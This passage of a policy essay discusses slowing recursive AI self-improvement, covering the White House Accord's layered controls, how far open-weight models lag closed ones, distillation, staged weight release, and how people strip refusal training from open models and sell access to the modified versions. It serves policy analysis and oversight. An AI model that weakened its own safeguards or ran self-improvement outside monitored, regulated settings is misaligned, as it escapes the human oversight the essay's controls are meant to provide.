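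Some of the people who want a slowdown also have little to gain from protecting Anthropic. Staff at rival companies signed the July letter. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Conitzer also wonders whether any company would choose to advertise its product by saying how much damage it could do.

Labs cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers lose when companies stop competing. This is presumably why Amodei asked for government support. A law that imposed the same limits on every frontier lab would remove the need for a private agreement and give someone other than the labs the final say.

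### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred to leave the matter to the companies, and it pushed back against Amodei's September essay. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

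1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

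The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

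The four layers do not limit how fast a company may improve its models or how much of its research it may automate. A lab could satisfy every auditor and still let each new model start work on its successor the same day. The accord also gives the outside auditor no power to stop a training run. It does cover training as well as finished products, so the auditors could examine some of the work relevant to RSI if the companies let them.

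## What open release does to the pace of AI and to safeguards

The White House Accord commits only the six American companies that signed it. Other developers, many of them Chinese, keep publishing the weights of models that trail the best closed ones by a few months. Anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement needs to know how these releases affect the pace of frontier AI development, and how soon they would undo a slowdown among the leading developers.

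### Shared methods and thinner profits

Openness can speed up AI because developers build on methods that others publish. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, about the flagship model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, gives one example. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a more efficient way for a language model to handle long texts. Nathan Lambert credits academics with much of the progress on such designs. By mid-2026, frontier models, including K3, used close variants of the method. Moonshot says these and other improvements made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor.

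Sharing can also save compute. According to *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026), most of the compute behind a leading model goes to research rather than the final training run. Suppose a lab needs 80 units of compute for experiments and 20 for the final run. If other labs' published results let it skip half the experiments, it needs 60 units instead of 100.

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues the opposite. "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist," he wrote after K3 appeared, and Lambert agrees. Cheap open models force closed labs to accept lower profits, which leaves them less money for the next model. Investors then expect these companies to be worth less and invest less in them. Lambert thinks this is good for society because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities, although he doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic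 from being among the most valuable companies.

The size of the effect depends on how long a lab stays ahead. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says labs recoup much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose a model earns $500 million a month while it is ahead and $100 million a month afterwards. Over a year, it would earn $3.6 billion with a six-month lead and $2.4 billion, a third less, with a three-month lead.

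One reply is that open models aren't cheap enough yet. Lambert (2026) says in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that chips are so scarce that companies serving open models can also charge high margins. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

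The other reply is more worrying for people who want a slowdown. A shorter lead leaves less money for research, but it also means that any delay uses up a larger share of the lead. A lab that postpones a release by six weeks loses about a quarter of a six-month lead but about half of a three-month one. Open competitors could therefore leave a lab with less money for research and also make it less willing to pause.

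The speedup comes mainly from published methods, and the loss of profit from published weights. James Landay, quoted by Stanford HAI, says open weights answer only the question "Can I run this?" Closed labs can read everyone else's papers without publishing their own, so open methods help them too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Such releases probably speed up the frontier less than fully open ones would. But nobody has measured the net effect, and it may be small while chips are scarce.

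### How far open models trail

Evaluators measure the lag by checking when a closed model first scored as high as a given open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such measurements, and Lambert (2026) gives the most recent one in *Podcast #21*.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
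| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Lambert, December 2026 | General capability | 4 to 6 months for Chinese models, 6 for the best American one |

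In May the average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The shorter estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can see the questions on public tests and train their models for them. The measured lag also depends on which tests are chosen. In October 2026, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a prominent index. Days later, the index's publisher switched to harder tests, including more scientific work, and eight closed models scored above K3.1 Pro.

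These estimates also count from the day a closed model went on sale. If a lab had already used the model internally for two months, an open model released four months after that date would be six months behind the lab. The gap may be even wider in the skills that matter most for RSI, since Lambert says OpenAI and Anthropic now care less about public benchmarks than about uses such as automating their own research.

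### A slowdown for the leaders alone

Suppose open developers are L months behind and keep working at full speed, while the closed labs slow to a fraction s of their normal speed. The open developers then catch up after

L ÷ (1 − s)

months. With a four-month lag, this takes four months if the closed labs stop and eight if they work at half speed. With a seven-month lag, it takes 7 and 14 months. From then on, the most capable model in the world is one that anyone can download, and further restraint by the closed labs no longer holds back the frontier.

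Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because followers lose a source of ideas when the leaders slow down, and most open developers have far less compute. But the gap would start to shrink at once. If the leaders moved at half speed and followers kept their pace, a lead worth four months of progress would be worth only two after four months. Lambert calls this gap a "natural buffer" because it lets people study a new capability in models that a company can monitor before anyone can run an equivalent privately. A slowdown therefore has to cover every developer who reaches the frontier, including those who publish their weights.

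### Distillation

Capability can also spread from a model whose weights stay secret. A developer can distil the model by training another one on its answers, which passes on some of its skills without repeating the research behind them. Amodei objects that this lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and so partly evade export controls.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defends distillation, which developers also use to evaluate and validate models. But it supports targeted rules against abuse of distillation, as does Amodei, so the two sides disagree less about the law than about how much distillation matters.

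Amodei thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Lambert sees K3 as evidence that distillation contributed little, and notes that a model trained on another model's outputs can sometimes outperform it. He gives more weight to Chinese researchers' skill and, in another Interconnects post, to reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which labs train their models. If he is right, stopping distillation would increase China's lag only slightly.

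It would also be difficult. Amodei has admitted that a lab can often identify the accounts responsible only after they have collected a great deal (TNW, 2026), and a developer who distils from an open-weight model doesn't need an account.

### What happens to the safeguards

Nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded, because each copy can run offline. When a company finds a dangerous fault in a closed model, it can change the filters for every customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

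People who run a model's weights themselves can leave out safeguards that sit outside the model, such as filters that check requests and staff who close suspicious accounts. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken them. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, which defends open models, describes these worries but answers that making a biological weapon also requires expertise, materials and access to a laboratory.

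People have removed the refusals from open models, and by October 2026 companies were selling online access to the modified models, including a version of a DeepSeek model. Their customers need neither the skill to modify a model nor the hardware to run one. These sales don't show how much dangerous help the modified models give.

Stronger protection may have to come from what a model learns. If developers could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of a model, they could publish the rest, and users would have no hidden ability to unlock. Anthropic and AE Studio have researched this approach, called modular training, and Amodei considers their work promising. But the approach would be hard to apply to RSI, for the same reason that a law against AI research abilities would be hard to write.

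The damage so far has been smaller than some people feared. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, has reached the level of hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April, yet he saw little evidence of great harm more than a month after its developer published the weights. However, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A month is also a short time in which to judge the harm, and Lambert thinks someone will eventually use a popular Chinese open model in a major attack.

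### Anthropic's position and its critics

K3's debut prompted the industry's open-weights letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. On 27 July Anthropic responded with *Our position on open-weights models*, in which Amodei opposes such a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

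His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. It could do this with a secret model, so a ban on open ones wouldn't help. He also worries about misuse and misalignment, and thinks open models may carry more risk because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. But a rule for legitimate American businesses would probably miss criminals. He wants governments to keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

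Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies that Anthropic just wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. His point is strongest when applied to the tests. Suppose an open model and a closed one could both help someone make a dangerous virus. The closed model's developer can pass the test by adding filters and monitoring. Users can remove these safeguards from an open model, so its developer may be able to comply only by not publishing it.

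Ramzanali (2026), in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, recommends that the Senate make testing mandatory and require developers to reduce the risks it reveals, in ways that suit each kind of model. He adds that no testing requirement should result in a ban on open-weight models. Taken strictly, that condition could force a regulator to allow a release that no safeguard could make acceptable. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes a better rule, which is to allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. Amodei could accept much of this, since he wants to use tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, but he and AI Frontiers would still have to agree on how much evidence a regulator needs to restrict a model.

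Testing would also be hard to enforce. Amodei says it would have to be global to work, and hopes that China will cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. If the United States alone required tests, it might block American open models while people everywhere downloaded Chinese ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also points out that closed labs could benefit from scrutiny of open ones. Amodei may still be right about the risks, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have someone other than the closed labs write the tests.

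### Models that can automate AI research

The case for publishing a model is strongest when the model is behind the frontier. By then, closed models with the same abilities have been on sale for months, so defenders have had time to prepare and publication adds fewer new dangers. People using the published model also have to catch up to the frontier before they can advance it.

Openly releasing a model that could automate most AI research could weaken safeguards even if the model trailed closed ones. If closed labs built such a model in January and open developers were six months behind, anyone with enough chips could start a self-improvement loop in July. Waiting periods and embedded evaluators work only at labs that a government knows about and can regulate. A restriction like the one on Claude Fable 5 would not bind people who ran an open model themselves.

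Howard's argument about concentrated power applies most strongly to AI that can automate AI research, because it could let a leader get far ahead of everyone else. But publishing the weights would not share that power equally, since people with more chips could run more automated researchers. The main beneficiaries would be companies and governments that were slightly behind the leader and already had large data centres.

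Lambert's argument that open models slow the leaders would also be somewhat weaker if a lab could automate its research. The lab would then gain from using its model as well as from selling access to it, and cheap competitors would reduce only the income from sales. Lambert supports open models but thinks that publishing one that is alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

### Releasing weights in stages

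Developers can delay publishing a model's weights. Moonshot launched K3 as a service and promised to release the weights 11 days later. For K3.1 Pro, it planned to wait about two weeks. Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, describes such delays as periods of exclusive access for the developer, so the motive may be mostly commercial.

A delay for safety would have to be longer than two weeks, which would barely cover the average repair of one serious software flaw. Security teams and outside testers could use the model first, then the public could use it through a monitored service. The developer would publish the weights only if no serious danger had emerged. Publishing too early is harder to correct than waiting too long, because a lab can't take a model back once its weights are public.

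Governments could also bar developers from releasing a model openly until closed models of similar ability had been in wide use for, say, six months. This would formalise the buffer that Lambert wants to keep, but it would also give the closed labs six months of higher profits, some of which they would spend on building more capable models.

A fixed delay before open release, such as six months, helps with software flaws because people can repair them in the meantime. It helps less with a model that can automate AI research, because the model will still have that ability when the delay ends. The release of such a model should instead depend on conditions, such as whether governments can detect large unmonitored training runs and whether alignment methods work on the successors it might build.

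Chinese developers would have to follow such a rule too, and in July President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Lambert infers that the Chinese government sees no meaningful risk in current models but would act if it measured one.
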